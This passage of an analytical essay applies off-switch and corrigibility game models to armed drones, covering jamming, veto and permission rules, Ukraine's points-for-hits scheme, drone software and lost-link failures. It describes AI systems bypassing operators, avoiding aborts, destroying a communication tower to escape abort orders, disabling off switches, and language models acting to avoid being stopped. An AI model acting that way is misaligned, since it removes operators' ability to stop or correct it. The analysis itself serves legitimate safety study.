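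Deferring to the operator is still better when the drone assigns a very high probability to the strike being right, but the gain is smaller. If the strike is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −20 otherwise, attacking at once has an expected value of 9.7 and deferring has one of 9.9. If circling while the drone waits reduces the value of deferring by 3 per cent, to 9.6, attacking at once is better.

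For a machine to benefit from deferring to a person, the person's decision also has to depend on what the action is worth. *The Off-Switch Game* contrasts a person at the switch with lightning, which would shut the machine down for no reason. If a strike is worth 4 on average and lightning stops 30 per cent of strikes at random, the average falls to 2.8 and the machine learns nothing. A jammer that blocks approvals has much the same effect, because its blocking doesn't depend on which attacks the operator would have approved. So uncertainty about a strike's worth gives a drone a reason to obey its operator, but not to treat jamming as an order to stop.

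It does give the drone a reason to protect its link. In the first example, contact with the operator is worth 6 points, because the drone's best option without it is to stand down, which scores 0. The drone would therefore climb 50 metres to stay in contact unless the climb took more than 6 points off its score, whereas a drone trained to be indifferent to aborts wouldn't make the climb.

### Adding a link that can fail

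Now let the link work with probability q, and suppose the operator answers every request with either a go or an abort. When the link works, the attack is worth 6 on average, as before. When it fails, the drone hears nothing. The operator would have answered either way, so the silence shows only that the link has failed, and the chance of a bad strike is still 40 per cent. The two possible instructions for that case are worth:

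- attack on silence: 6q + (−2)(1 − q)
- stand down on silence: 6q + 0(1 − q)

Standing down is better for every q below 1. But if a bad strike is worth −5 instead of −20, attacking without an answer is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4, which makes attacking the better choice.

| Chance that the link works | Bad strike −20: attack on silence | Bad strike −5: attack on silence | Either case: stand down on silence |
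|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.2 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 10% | −1.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 |

A better link makes the choice of instruction matter less, but it doesn't change which instruction is better. That depends only on whether an attack without any answer from the operator has a value above zero, which here means whether the harm from a bad strike is below 15.

This result differs from the first calculation, in which a good link made it much safer to strike on silence, because the operator there sent only aborts. Silence was therefore some evidence that the operator did not object. If the operator in the present example also sends only aborts, a drone that attacks on silence averages 6 − 8(1 − q) when a bad strike is worth −20. That is better than never attacking if the link works more than 25 per cent of the time.

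But the army could have done better by having its operators send approvals. At q = 0.9, attacking unless an abort arrives averages 5.2, and attacking only after an approval averages 5.4. The limit of 1,800 in the first calculation likewise determines when a drone should strike if its operators send only aborts. An army that can still choose its rule should compare the harm from a wrong strike with 90, the limit for a drone that receives no messages. If the harm is above 90, approvals are better, provided that they get through as often as aborts would.

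### When the operator and the drone see different things

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows, which is not true of a drone operator whose picture has frozen. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The situation is chosen at random, and the person and the machine each observe only part of it. The machine has the same three options as before, and both players receive the same payoff.

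In their main example, a person wants an assistant program to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code for the job is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

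If the assistant always waits, the person must decide based on the version alone. On average, running unknown code loses 1 on version 1.0 and gains 2 on version 2.0, so the person says no on 1.0 and yes on 2.0. The average payoff over all four combinations is 1.

The assistant and the person do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. The person still says no on 1.0 and yes on 2.0, and the average is now (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time. In half of those cases the person would have wanted it to act but couldn't know that, and in the other half the code fails without doing damage. A drone could be in a similar position if its camera shows what kind of vehicle is ahead while only the operator knows where friendly troops are.

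Garber and colleagues show that letting a machine communicate a little can make it defer less to a person. If the machine can report everything it sees, however, the person can make every decision and nobody is worse off. In their example, the machine makes one of three observations, two rare and one common. Suppose each rare observation has a 5 per cent chance.

| What the machine can send | What it does | How often it waits | Average payoff |
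|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always waits | 100% | 7.5 |
| One of two messages | Reports which rare case it sees, acts alone in the common case | 10% | 9.75 |
| One of three messages | Reports everything and waits | 100% | 10.25 |

Two messages can't distinguish three cases. By acting alone in the common case, the machine frees both messages for the rare ones, where the person most needs to know what it sees. (The published payoffs in fact leave a tie in the middle row, since a machine that always waits and uses one message for both the common case and a rare one also averages 9.75. Raising one payoff slightly breaks the tie in favour of acting alone, so the finding stands.)

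Cutting the messages from the person to the machine, which a jammer near the target disrupts most, can also reduce deference. In another of the paper's examples, the person can send a single yes-or-no signal before the machine chooses. The machine then waits 40 per cent of the time, acts alone 20 per cent and shuts itself off 40 per cent. Without the signal, it waits only 20 per cent of the time and shuts itself off the other 80 per cent. Less deference here means fewer actions, which most people would want from a jammed weapon.

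It isn't clear that these results should worry anyone. The machine defers less because doing so raises a payoff it shares with the person, and in optimal play extra communication never lowers that payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may leave out part of what people want, so a policy that maximizes it may still be bad. They leave open how often cases like their examples arise in practice. A designer who restores a few bits per second to a drone's jammed link should check how the drone uses them before assuming that it will defer more often.

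*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) would avoid this difficulty by ranking the machine's objectives. Waiting for the person comes first, keeping the off switch usable second and the task itself last, weighted so that the task can never outweigh the objectives above it. The machine then waits "whenever that action is available", regardless of what the machine or the person knows. But a drone in its final dive can't wait for long. And Nayebi's proof that such a machine benefits people on average relies on the switch-off command always shutting the machine down, which a jammer can prevent.

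### Veto and permission rules against a jammer

A weapon that attacks when it receives nothing from its operator follows a veto rule, and one that stands down follows a permission rule. An enemy who controls the communication channel can exploit either rule, but in different ways.

| What the enemy does | Under a veto rule | Under a permission rule |
|---|---|---|
| Jams the operator's message | An attack goes ahead that the operator tried to stop | An attack stops that the operator approved |
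| Forges the operator's message | An attack stops | An attack goes ahead |

Jamming a message is much easier than forging a coded one, so the first row matters more. Under a permission rule, every jammer protects anything near it, and armies that want autonomous drones object to this.

The calculation with q treated link failure as an accident that hits good and bad strikes equally often. Enemies choose where to put their jammers. Return to the strike worth +10 or −20, and let the link work with different probabilities at right and wrong targets:

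| Where the enemy jams | Link works at right targets | Link works at wrong targets | Veto rule | Permission rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly around real targets | 10% | 90% | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Everywhere | 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Mainly around wrong targets | 90% | 10% | −1.2 | 5.4 |

The top row is the best case for a veto rule. If the enemy jams signals only around real military equipment, approvals fail where the army needs them, but an operator can still abort an attack on a civilian van on an unjammed road. Militaries put portable jammers on valuable equipment, which gives this row some support. However, large jammers block signals to everything across a wide area, and an enemy who knows the rule can change where it jams. For example, it could put a jammer beside an inflatable tank, so that an operator who recognized the decoy could not call off the attack and save the drone for a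 better target.

A permission rule also limits how much the enemy can achieve by jamming. If jamming blocks every message, the army's average is 0 under a permission rule, because no drone attacks. Under a veto rule, it is −2 when a bad strike is worth −20, and +4 when a bad strike is worth −5. An army that can't predict where the enemy will jam therefore has good reason to require permission for attacks where a mistake would do great harm, and less reason when the target is a drone or a jamming antenna in an empty field.

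The United States applied a permission rule to its nuclear bombers in the 1950s. *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, published by the State Department, describes a "Fail Safe" concept under which the bombers on alert could be launched but would not continue to their targets "unless specifically instructed to do so". According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, crews that reached the Fail Safe point without coded orders to proceed had to turn back. An enemy who blocked the code could in principle have stopped the attack. The Air Force accepted this because a mistaken nuclear strike would have been far worse than a missed one.

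The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents, describes a further precaution from a 1958 exercise that kept B-52s in the air around the clock. Headquarters sent the crews frequent radio messages that needed no answer. A crew that kept receiving these messages had evidence that its radio worked, so if no go-code came, it could infer that headquarters had chosen not to send one.

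An attack drone can't wait for hours as bombers could, but its operator can give permission early. If the operator approves the strike before the drone enters the jammed zone, a jammer on the target can't block the approval, and later silence matters only because the situation may have changed since. Suppose the target was certainly correct at approval and has a 1 per cent chance of changing status each minute, the rate used earlier for a van on a public road. After 72 seconds of silence, striking is worthwhile if the harm of a wrong strike is less than about 820. After 20 minutes the limit is about 45. Early approval followed by a short veto period keeps much of the benefit of both rules, but the approval becomes outdated if the drone loiters.

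### Operators who make mistakes

These results all assume that the operator knows what they want and chooses correctly. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) instead gives the person in the off-switch game a probability of acting rationally. Similarly, suppose the operator gives the wrong answer with probability e. If a bad strike is worth −5, then deferring to the operator is worth 6(1 − e) − 2e and attacking at once is worth 4, so the drone does better to attack without asking if it estimates e at more than 25 per cent. If a bad strike is worth −20, the drone does better to stand down without asking once e exceeds about 43 per cent.

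*The Off-Switch Game* defends letting a machine override an unreliable user, with the example of a driverless car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. The argument is sound for a toddler, but in a weapon it means that the operator's control depends on the software's estimate of the operator's reliability. Few armies would knowingly buy such a weapon, and a tired pilot with poor information may well make enough mistakes for the software to ignore an abort command.

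The drone's confidence makes this worse. A drone that is certain a strike is worth 10 gets 10 by attacking, but only 9.5 by deferring to an operator who wrongly stops 5 per cent of good strikes. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a machine that is too sure what an irrational person wants has less reason to let them switch it off, while one that is too unsure defers too often to be of much use. Designers would have to match the drone's uncertainty to its actual error rate, which is hard to measure in combat.

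Operators' inattention affects what a weapon should infer from silence even more than jamming does. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks should be stopped, but operators notice the problem in only 60. If 5 per cent of messages are blocked, 57 aborts arrive and 43 wrong attacks continue in silence. The chance that a silent attack is wrong rises from 0.6 to 4.6 per cent, and the limit for the harm of a wrong strike falls from 1,800 to about 210. A perfect link would raise that limit only to 225.

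### Objectives that leave something out

A machine defers in these models because it is uncertain about the considerations that could lead its operator to abort. Suppose the software assigns +10 to any strike on a vehicle that matches its stored image, whoever is on board. It may be uncertain whether a vehicle matches, but its objective leaves no room for uncertainty about how the passengers affect the strike's value. If the operator aborts because the soldiers have got off the bus, the software can only interpret the abort as the operator's mistake about whether the bus matches the image.

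Something similar can happen if the drone has another way to learn what a strike is worth. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the machine can get this information only from the person, but acknowledges that a machine with other sources might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. A drone might do this by flying out of contact to look more closely at the target.

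Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even a machine with a correct and benevolent goal may not defer to humans. If it treats that goal as settled and sees no corrective value in human oversight, it gains from making an override less likely. It can do this without harming anyone, so a goal of protecting people doesn't forbid it. Clark accepts that a machine with real doubts about its goal would defer if those doubts were well calibrated and the people in charge were rational. Clark also accepts that there is dispute over how common settled goals are in practice.

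The games of Hadfield-Menell and Garber also last only one round, and asking carries no penalty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps, but its machine asks because of rewards it has learned rather than because it is unsure what people want, so the problem of setting those rewards correctly returns.

Somebody also has to choose a number for how bad a wrong strike is. In the models, enough good strikes can offset a wrong one, but IHL doesn't let an army attack a civilian bus because its attacks have good results on average. The choice of number can by itself determine what the drone does. With 90 per cent of messages blocked, a drone that hears nothing will attack if the designer has entered 50 for a wrong strike, but turn away if the designer has entered 500.

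## Whether the conflict occurs in real systems

The attack drones now in service do not seem to assign numerical values to right or wrong strikes. Avoiding an abort can bring a gain only if somebody rewards hits. That reward might be built into the drone's software, used in training that software, built into a program that directs a group of drones, or given to the crew. Ukraine awards its drone units points for confirmed hits, and this scheme resembles Colonel Hamilton's story more closely than most of the software does.

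### Software in fielded drones

Most drones with onboard guidance appear to combine three parts. A recognition model finds and labels objects in the camera image, a tracker follows one object from frame to frame, and a steering rule turns the drone to keep that object in the right part of the image. Simple lock-on systems can omit the recognition model because the pilot marks the object.

Engineers train a recognition model on images in which people have already marked the tanks and trucks, adjusting the model until its answers match the marks as closely as possible. This training also reduces a number, the model's error, but the error depends only on the images and their labels. These don't include an operator or a radio link, so the model can't learn from them that an abort is something to avoid.

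In flight, the model gives each object a confidence score, such as 0.9 that it is a truck, and the software may pick the object with the highest score. The software chooses only among objects already in view and doesn't compare routes, such as one along a ridge and one through a valley. Losing contact with the operator doesn't raise the scores.

Makers seldom publish their code, so this description could be wrong for some drones. One of the closest examinations was in Zaporizhzhia, where Ukrainian investigators say they read stored terrain images and a list of targets on a Russian drone's computer. A program that compares the camera's view with stored images would need both, but it wouldn't need a reward.

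Such software is much more likely to pick the wrong target than to resist its operator. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 vehicles on a road are military, and the model flags 90 per cent of the military vehicles and 5 per cent of the civilian ones. It classifies about 95 per cent of all the vehicles correctly, but it flags 45 military vehicles and about 48 civilian ones, so more than half of those it flags are civilian. The tracker can also fail, as it apparently did when a Lancet-3 swerved away from an armoured vehicle and into a pile of debris.

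A drone may also fly on after an abort because its software never checks for one. Many times a second, the control program takes a picture, updates the track and steers. An abort works only if this cycle also checks for the order. A programmer might forget the check, or might deliberately make the drone ignore its radio after lock-on so that a forged command can't divert it. NORDA's Underdog evidently lets the pilot retake control, since the pilot whom The New York Times watched did so just before each impact.

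Nobody could tell from a single flight whether a drone was missing an abort check or had learned to avoid aborts, but the two would behave differently over many flights. If the check were missing, every abort would fail, whatever route the drone took. A drone that had learned to avoid aborts might obey every one it received, but it would favour routes on which few arrived.

### Reinforcement learning in air combat and drone racing

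Reinforcement learning trains programs with a reward, and some of its best-known results in flight come from fighter aircraft and racing drones. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against each other with guns only. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none. The simulator gave the programs the opponent's exact position, which real sensors often can't provide.

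Designers usually reward such programs for parts of a fight as well as for the result. Lockheed Martin's runner-up used separately trained policies for getting behind the opponent and for shooting, each with its own reward. The simulated fights had no operator who could call off an attack, so the policies learned nothing about aborts.

DARPA and the US Air Force later used learned policies to fly a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. The first such flights were in December 2022, and in September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots in the X-62A's cockpit could switch the policy off at any time, though DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

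In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew a similar program, Centaur, in a Gripen E fighter. Centaur handled the manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range and signalled when to fire, but the pilot decided whether to shoot.

In both aircraft, the pilot used a switch within arm's reach to stop the software. The switch was separate from the learned policy, and no jammer could block it. If the simulator never included that switch, the policy could not have learned that being switched off reduces its reward. An attack drone has nobody on board, so its developers can include a separate switch but cannot make the connection to it as dependable.

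Racing drones have a simpler reward. In training, Swift, a racing drone that researchers in Zurich described in 2023, earned reward for moving towards the next gate and keeping it in the camera's view, and lost reward for crashing. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human former world champions in Abu Dhabi, using a neural network that sent commands directly to the motors.

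Swift's designers rewarded the drone for keeping the gate in its camera's view, because it flies worse when it loses sight of the gate. The designers of an attack drone could similarly reward it for staying where its radio works. If they instead reward it only for reaching the target quickly, it may learn to fly low behind hills because that route is faster or safer, even if its training includes no abort commands. It would then be just as hard to call back as a drone that had learned to hide from abort commands.

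Reinforcement learning can already produce policies that fly an aircraft well enough for the conflict to matter. A policy would learn to avoid aborts only if developers also simulated them and scored them as failures. No public evidence shows that any army has fielded an attack drone trained this way.

### Planners and language models that direct groups

A planner is a program that compares many possible sequences of actions and chooses the one with the best predicted score. Unlike a recognition model, it can try to maximize a score during the mission. Suppose an army scores a planner on the missile sites its drones destroy. If the planner's model of the battlefield includes the fact that abort commands arrive through a communication tower and lower the score, the planner can calculate, without any training, that destroying the tower would lead to a higher score.

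If the planner's model leaves out abort orders, destroying the tower gains no points. Designers can usually leave these orders out because the planner does not need to predict them. When an order to spare a target arrives, the software removes that target from the list and plans again for the rest. The conflict arises if designers want realistic forecasts of how many attacks will go ahead and therefore have the planner predict how often its own side will intervene.

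Researchers have proposed using language models for some of this work. In 2024, the US Army Research Laboratory described COA-GPT, a prototype that turns a commander's written mission into plans for units in a modified version of the game StarCraft II, then revises the plans after the commander comments. The researchers used the game's score to evaluate the plans but did not train the language model on it.

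The concern depends less on a reward for hits when a language model controls the drone. The model has learned from a great deal of text about war, radios and chains of command, so it can connect a tower with the orders that come through it. If it directs a group, it can also sacrifice one drone to save the others. Language models have sometimes acted in tests to avoid being stopped. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show what a model would do in charge of drones.

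Nobody seems to have published a simulation of Hamilton's full scenario, with an armed drone, an operator who can refuse, and a tower to destroy. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a much simpler test, in which a learner must cross a small grid to reach a goal. An interruption may stop it on the way, unless it first takes a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. This tests whether a given learning rule leads the learner to avoid interruption when doing so increases its reward.

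A full simulation would be fairly easy to build but would prove little, because its builders would themselves choose the scoring that rewards a drone for avoiding abort commands. Evidence from a real weapons programme would be more informative, especially a record of what its simulator included and how it scored an abort.

### Ukraine's points for confirmed hits

Ukraine's scheme is called the Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints. A unit films a strike and uploads the video to DELTA, the army's battlefield information system, and analysts award points if they can confirm the hit. The scheme began as a pilot in August 2024, according to *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025). Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said that about 95 per cent of Ukraine's drone units had joined by April 2026, in *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered*, an article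 on the Ukrainian site Censor.NET.

Units spend the points at Brave1 Market, a government website. *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists FPV drones, heavy bomber drones, ground robots and jamming equipment among the goods. *Army of Drones.Bonus* reports that the site has since added components, including communication equipment and repeaters. A unit can therefore also use its points to improve its communication links. *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) reports, from official figures, that units ordered $1 billion worth of equipment in the market's first year.

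Officials keep the values secret, but many have become public, according to *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The table's infantry values come from NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills*, which relays reporting by The Times. The values for drone operators and prisoners come from the Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’*, and those for vehicles come from the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*.

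The dollar values are a rough conversion. Укрінформ's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) ("The National Guard has accumulated over 1.7 million points on Brave1 Market for combat results") equates those points with $195 million, or about $115 each.

| Confirmed result | Points | Approximate value | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantryman wounded | 8 | $920 | May 2026 |
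| Infantryman killed | 12 | $1,400 | May 2026 |
| Drone operator killed | 25 | $2,900 | November 2025 |
| Soldier captured with a drone | 120 | $14,000 | November 2025 |
| Tank damaged | 20 | $2,300 | 2025 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | $4,600 | 2025 |
| Rocket launcher destroyed | up to 50 | $5,700 | 2025 |

The government made the most recent change on 4 December 2026 by amending a Cabinet resolution, according to *В пять раз больше мотивации* ("Five times more motivation") (Бондаренко, 2026). Short-range air defence units now earn five times as many points for a jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 drone as for an ordinary Shahed.

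### How the points affect the choice of target

Fedorov told the BBC that "when we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes". Early in the scheme, a dead infantryman earned 2 points by the BBC's account and 3 by Shevko's. A tank earned as much as 13 to 20 infantrymen, and some crews chased armoured vehicles while Russian infantry came dangerously close. Officials raised the value of an infantryman to 6 points and then, in September 2025, to 12, so a tank now earns only about as much as three infantrymen.

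Ukrainian units reported killing more than 18,000 Russian soldiers with drones that September, twice as many as in October 2024, according to Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*. In March 2026 the ministry counted more than 35,300 killed or seriously wounded. The points scheme does not explain the whole increase. The head of Brave1, the agency that devised it, said in the Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer that Russia had pulled its equipment back and was relying on small infantry groups, so crews had more soldiers and fewer vehicles to attack. The figures also come from the government that runs the scheme.

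Some soldiers think the points have led crews to focus too much on infantry. Ryan O'Leary, an American who commanded a company in Ukraine's 59th Brigade, argued in early 2026 that crews were killing infantry at the front while neglecting vehicles, launch sites and communications 20 to 40 km behind it. Gusiev reports two replies in *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering*.

Oleksandr Karpyuk, an officer in the same brigade, broadly agreed but also blamed jamming. Russian jammers block the two frequencies on which most Ukrainian FPV drones send video, so the drones no longer reach the rear. Robert Brovdi, who commands the Unmanned Systems Forces, said all corps commanders ask his units to attack infantry, and he has too few crews to do more. Infantry made up 39 per cent of his units' targets, compared with a planned 30 per cent.

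These explanations can all be true. Jamming makes distant targets hard to hit, commanders ask for nearby ones, and the points reward crews for hitting the soldiers they can reach. Nobody has separated the three effects, so not every change in crews' behaviour should be treated as a response to the reward.

Points can also distort how units work together. A soldier called Dymytro complained to the BBC that units spend too much time claiming each other's hits and deliberately strike vehicles others have already disabled. Shevko adds that some units withhold intelligence from their neighbours or move drones from quiet sectors to busy ones. In *Gamified War in Ukraine*, Al-Majdalani (2026) connects such behaviour with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

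Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands a drone regiment, blames selfish commanders instead and says they are a minority. He describes two units that disputed a hit because each wanted the other to have the credit. In El HuffPost's *Ucrania ha repartido 181.000 drones y robots* ("Ukraine has distributed 181,000 drones and robots"), Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War says the scheme encourages units to go after harder targets, and that this seems to be working.

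Ukraine has answered several criticisms by changing the point values. In 2025 Karpyuk objected that a skilled drone operator was worth only 3.2 points while an infantryman was worth up to 12. An operator is now worth about twice as much as an infantryman. Each revision corrects a distortion only after crews or commanders have noticed it. Hamilton's trainers also changed the scoring only after a problem had appeared, when they deducted points for killing the operator.

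Others object to the scheme itself. *UK defence chief goes close to Ukraine 'kill zone'* reports that the head of Britain's armed forces, who watched Ukrainian analysts confirm kills, said the "glamorification of killing" made him uncomfortable. Ukrainian officials reply that the scheme is meant to motivate soldiers and get equipment to the front quickly. Al-Majdalani notes that it also rewards using ground robots to evacuate the wounded.

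### What a crew loses by calling off an attack

Бондаренко lists what earns points: hitting and destroying targets, laying mines, logistics, evacuation and reconnaissance. Calling off an attack is not on the list. The formula from Hamilton's case therefore applies directly. If a crew ought to abort one attack in ten on infantry, and every completed attack kills a soldier and passes verification, never aborting is worth 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 extra points per attack, or about $140 in equipment. (The abort rate is invented.)

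The 120 points for a prisoner, by contrast, reward restraint. An attack that would certainly kill a soldier is worth 12 points, while holding off is worth 120 times the chance that he surrenders and reaches Ukrainian lines, so holding off scores better when that chance exceeds 10 per cent. But the system gives no points for sparing a wounded man whom nobody can collect, or a family beside a truck.

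The gap between 8 points for wounding a soldier and 12 for killing him is more troubling. If a unit can claim the difference, a second strike on a wounded soldier adds 4 points, just as a second strike on a damaged tank could add 20. IHL forbids attacking a soldier whose wounds have left him defenceless, so the scheme should never award points for it, but the published values don't show whether it does.

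One video submitted for points shows how hard such cases are to judge. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a Russian soldier who notices a Ukrainian drone only when it is almost on him, throws his hands above his head and starts to run. The picture cuts out, and a second drone films his body. He may have been surrendering or simply terrified, and the pilot may have had no time to turn away. The video is not evidence that points influenced the pilot. But turning away would have earned the crew points only if someone had then captured him.

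Unlike Hamilton's drone, a Ukrainian crew has a reason to keep the video link working. A drone pilot told Shevko that crews claiming a hit need footage from the attacking drone on its approach and from a second drone that shows the result. Crews often lack one of the two, sometimes because the attacking drone's video fails just before impact. Another unit flies drones 10 to 15 km behind Russian lines and gets no credit for hits it can't film. Under these rules, a unit would get few points for a drone that transmits nothing, like those near Bakhmut after they reportedly cut their links. However, a crew gets the same points for a filmed hit whether or not the drone could still receive an abort command.

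The points may also influence what manufacturers build. The founder of Uforce, a Ukrainian defence company, told The Times that firms can see directly from the market how effective their products are in combat, NDTV reports. Units that want points will buy the drones that hit the most targets, so manufacturers have little incentive to add an abort function, which earns no points. No report shows a manufacturer removing one for this reason.

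### Which assumptions hold for which systems

The behavior in Hamilton's story could occur only if a system is rewarded for hits, loses reward when it receives an abort, has some information about when aborts can arrive, and can affect the link. The table compares these requirements with existing systems and those researchers have proposed.

| System | Rewards hits | Aborts reduce the reward | Has information about aborts | Can affect the link |
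|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with terminal guidance | No | No | No | Hardly |
| Drone with onboard target selection | Not as reported | Not as reported | Not as reported | Yes, if it chooses its route |
| Learned flight policy | Possibly, in training | Only if the simulator scores them as losses | Only with inputs such as signal strength or terrain | Yes |
| Planner for a group | Yes, if that is its score | Only if it predicts them | Only if its model includes the link | Yes |
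| Language model directing a group | Not normally | Unclear | Probably | Yes, through the drones |
| Crew under Ukraine's scheme | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the human crew meets every requirement. Crews also have orders, legal duties and consciences, none of which Hamilton's drone had, and there is no published case of a crew ignoring an abort order to earn points. But in an FPV attack, the pilot is usually the person who would call it off. The reward therefore influences the decision to abort before anyone sends a command, and a better radio can't correct that influence.

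A planner is the likeliest software to meet the requirements next, since its designers would only have to add aborts to its predictions.

Crews' rewards could also influence the software through its training data. Developers already use the scheme's verified strike videos to train AI models, according to *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered*. Units have no reason to upload an attack they called off, because it earns nothing. If a model were trained on these videos to decide when to attack, its training data would include thousands of completed strikes and hardly any attacks that a pilot called off.

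## Technical ways to keep an abort working, or to do without one

A crew may decide to call off an attack but be unable to reach the drone. Engineers can make the abort command harder to jam, or give the drone instructions before launch that limit the damage if no command arrives. One such instruction is the lost-link rule, which every drone already has, if only by default.

### What a drone can do when the link fails

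Drones meant to be recovered usually return to the launch point when they lose contact. This protects anyone near the target and saves the aircraft, but it ends the attack and brings a live warhead back over the unit that launched it.

A drone also needs reliable navigation to return to base. In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170, an American stealth reconnaissance drone. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the link, which made the drone switch to autopilot, and then sent it false satellite signals so that it landed where it calculated its base to be. American officials blamed a malfunction, and Iran never proved its account. But a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys showed in 2012 that the method is feasible, by using false GPS signals to push a small uncrewed helicopter out of position.

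Sometimes the software fails to apply the rule. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, another uncrewed helicopter, lost its link on a test flight in Maryland. It should have followed a stored procedure and returned, but it flew about 37 km and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control. The Navy found a software fault.

A drone can also circle and wait for the link to come back. This suits a failure caused by a hill or a brief burst of jamming, and it gives people time to look at the target again. Waiting drains the battery and exposes the drone to gunfire. Circling inside the jammed zone won't restore the link, so the drone should first fly back to the last place where the link worked. A jammer with a generator will outlast any battery, so a circling drone always needs a second rule for when its power runs low.

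Landing avoids an explosion but leaves an armed drone for whoever finds it. In spring 2026, four Ukrainian drones came down in Finland. Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026) ("Explosives in the drones that strayed into Finland") says they were fixed-wing Vendettas, roughly two metres by two, each with a few kilograms of explosive. One blew up when it hit some trees. The authorities destroyed the other three in controlled explosions, so any self-destruct devices they carried had not worked by then. Finland is at peace and could send bomb disposal teams, but a village near the front may wait a long time for one.

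### The boat in Constanța harbour

The best-documented problem with a self-destruct rule involved uncrewed boats. According to Romania Insider's *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones*, Ukraine said it lost contact with four Sargan-3000 boats packed with explosives on the afternoon of 4 June 2026, near Sevastopol and about 250 km from the Romanian coast. It blamed Russian electronic warfare. The boats had a timed self-destruct command, which nobody could cancel without a link.

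Romanian officials found one of the four boats at about 05:50 the next morning, stuck at a berth in the civilian port of Constanța, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Blames Jamming as Drone Strays into Romanian Port and Explodes* (2026). At 09:54 the Ukrainian navy told the Romanian navy when to expect explosions. The boat blew up 33 minutes later, while the authorities were still looking for a way to deactivate it. They had evacuated the area, and nobody was hurt. The other three boats exploded at sea.

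So all four devices did what their makers intended, and one did it in a harbour. A timer knows nothing about place.

If the reported time and place are right, the boat's engine probably kept running for much of the night after it lost contact. Even if contact broke at noon, the boat covered at least 250 km in under 18 hours, or about 14 km/h, much faster than a current would carry it. Its arrival still looks like an accident. Romania's president said the boat had drifted, and The Maritime Executive's *Mystery Surrounds Drone Explosion in Port of Constanta* (2026) describes it tangled in a pollution boom some three nautical miles inside the harbour entrance. A rule that stopped the engine when the link failed would have left the boat within a few dozen kilometres of where it lost contact.

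Romania's defence minister asked Ukraine to program its sea drones to self-destruct in safe areas if they stray. By July the two countries were discussing a protocol under which Ukraine would warn Romania whenever it lost control of a drone, and would set the drones to explode earlier (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania in talks with Ukraine to prevent further drone-related incidents*).

It is easier to guarantee that a boat will explode early than that it will explode in a safe area. A boat whose navigation has failed can't work out whether it is in a safe area, but a timer works without a position. If a boat with a top speed of 80 km/h (an invented figure) loses its link 250 km from the coast, a three-hour timer that starts at that moment would detonate the boat before it could reach the coast.

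### Finishing the attack, or looking for another

Armies that use terminal guidance have in effect chosen another rule, under which the drone finishes the attack if a person has approved the target. This keeps most of the military value, but it fails when something changes after the approval. It can also fail without anyone noticing, if the drone loses the approved truck behind smoke and then locks on to a similar one. To prevent this, the approval has to lapse when the tracker loses the target, or at most a second or two later.

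The last option is for the drone to keep searching. This preserves the chance of a hit on every flight, even if no person ever saw a target, but it also gives the software the most opportunities to choose wrongly when nobody can intervene. The Molniya that dived at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, and therefore no link to an operator, so this was its only option.

The boat in Constanța stopped a few hundred metres from an oil terminal, which led to speculation, mentioned in The Maritime Executive, that it was using automated targeting to look for Russian energy sites. Later official accounts do not support this. Still, software that matches shapes would have trouble telling a Romanian oil terminal from a Russian one, which makes a weapon dangerous if it keeps searching for targets after it has strayed.

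### Losing the position instead of the link

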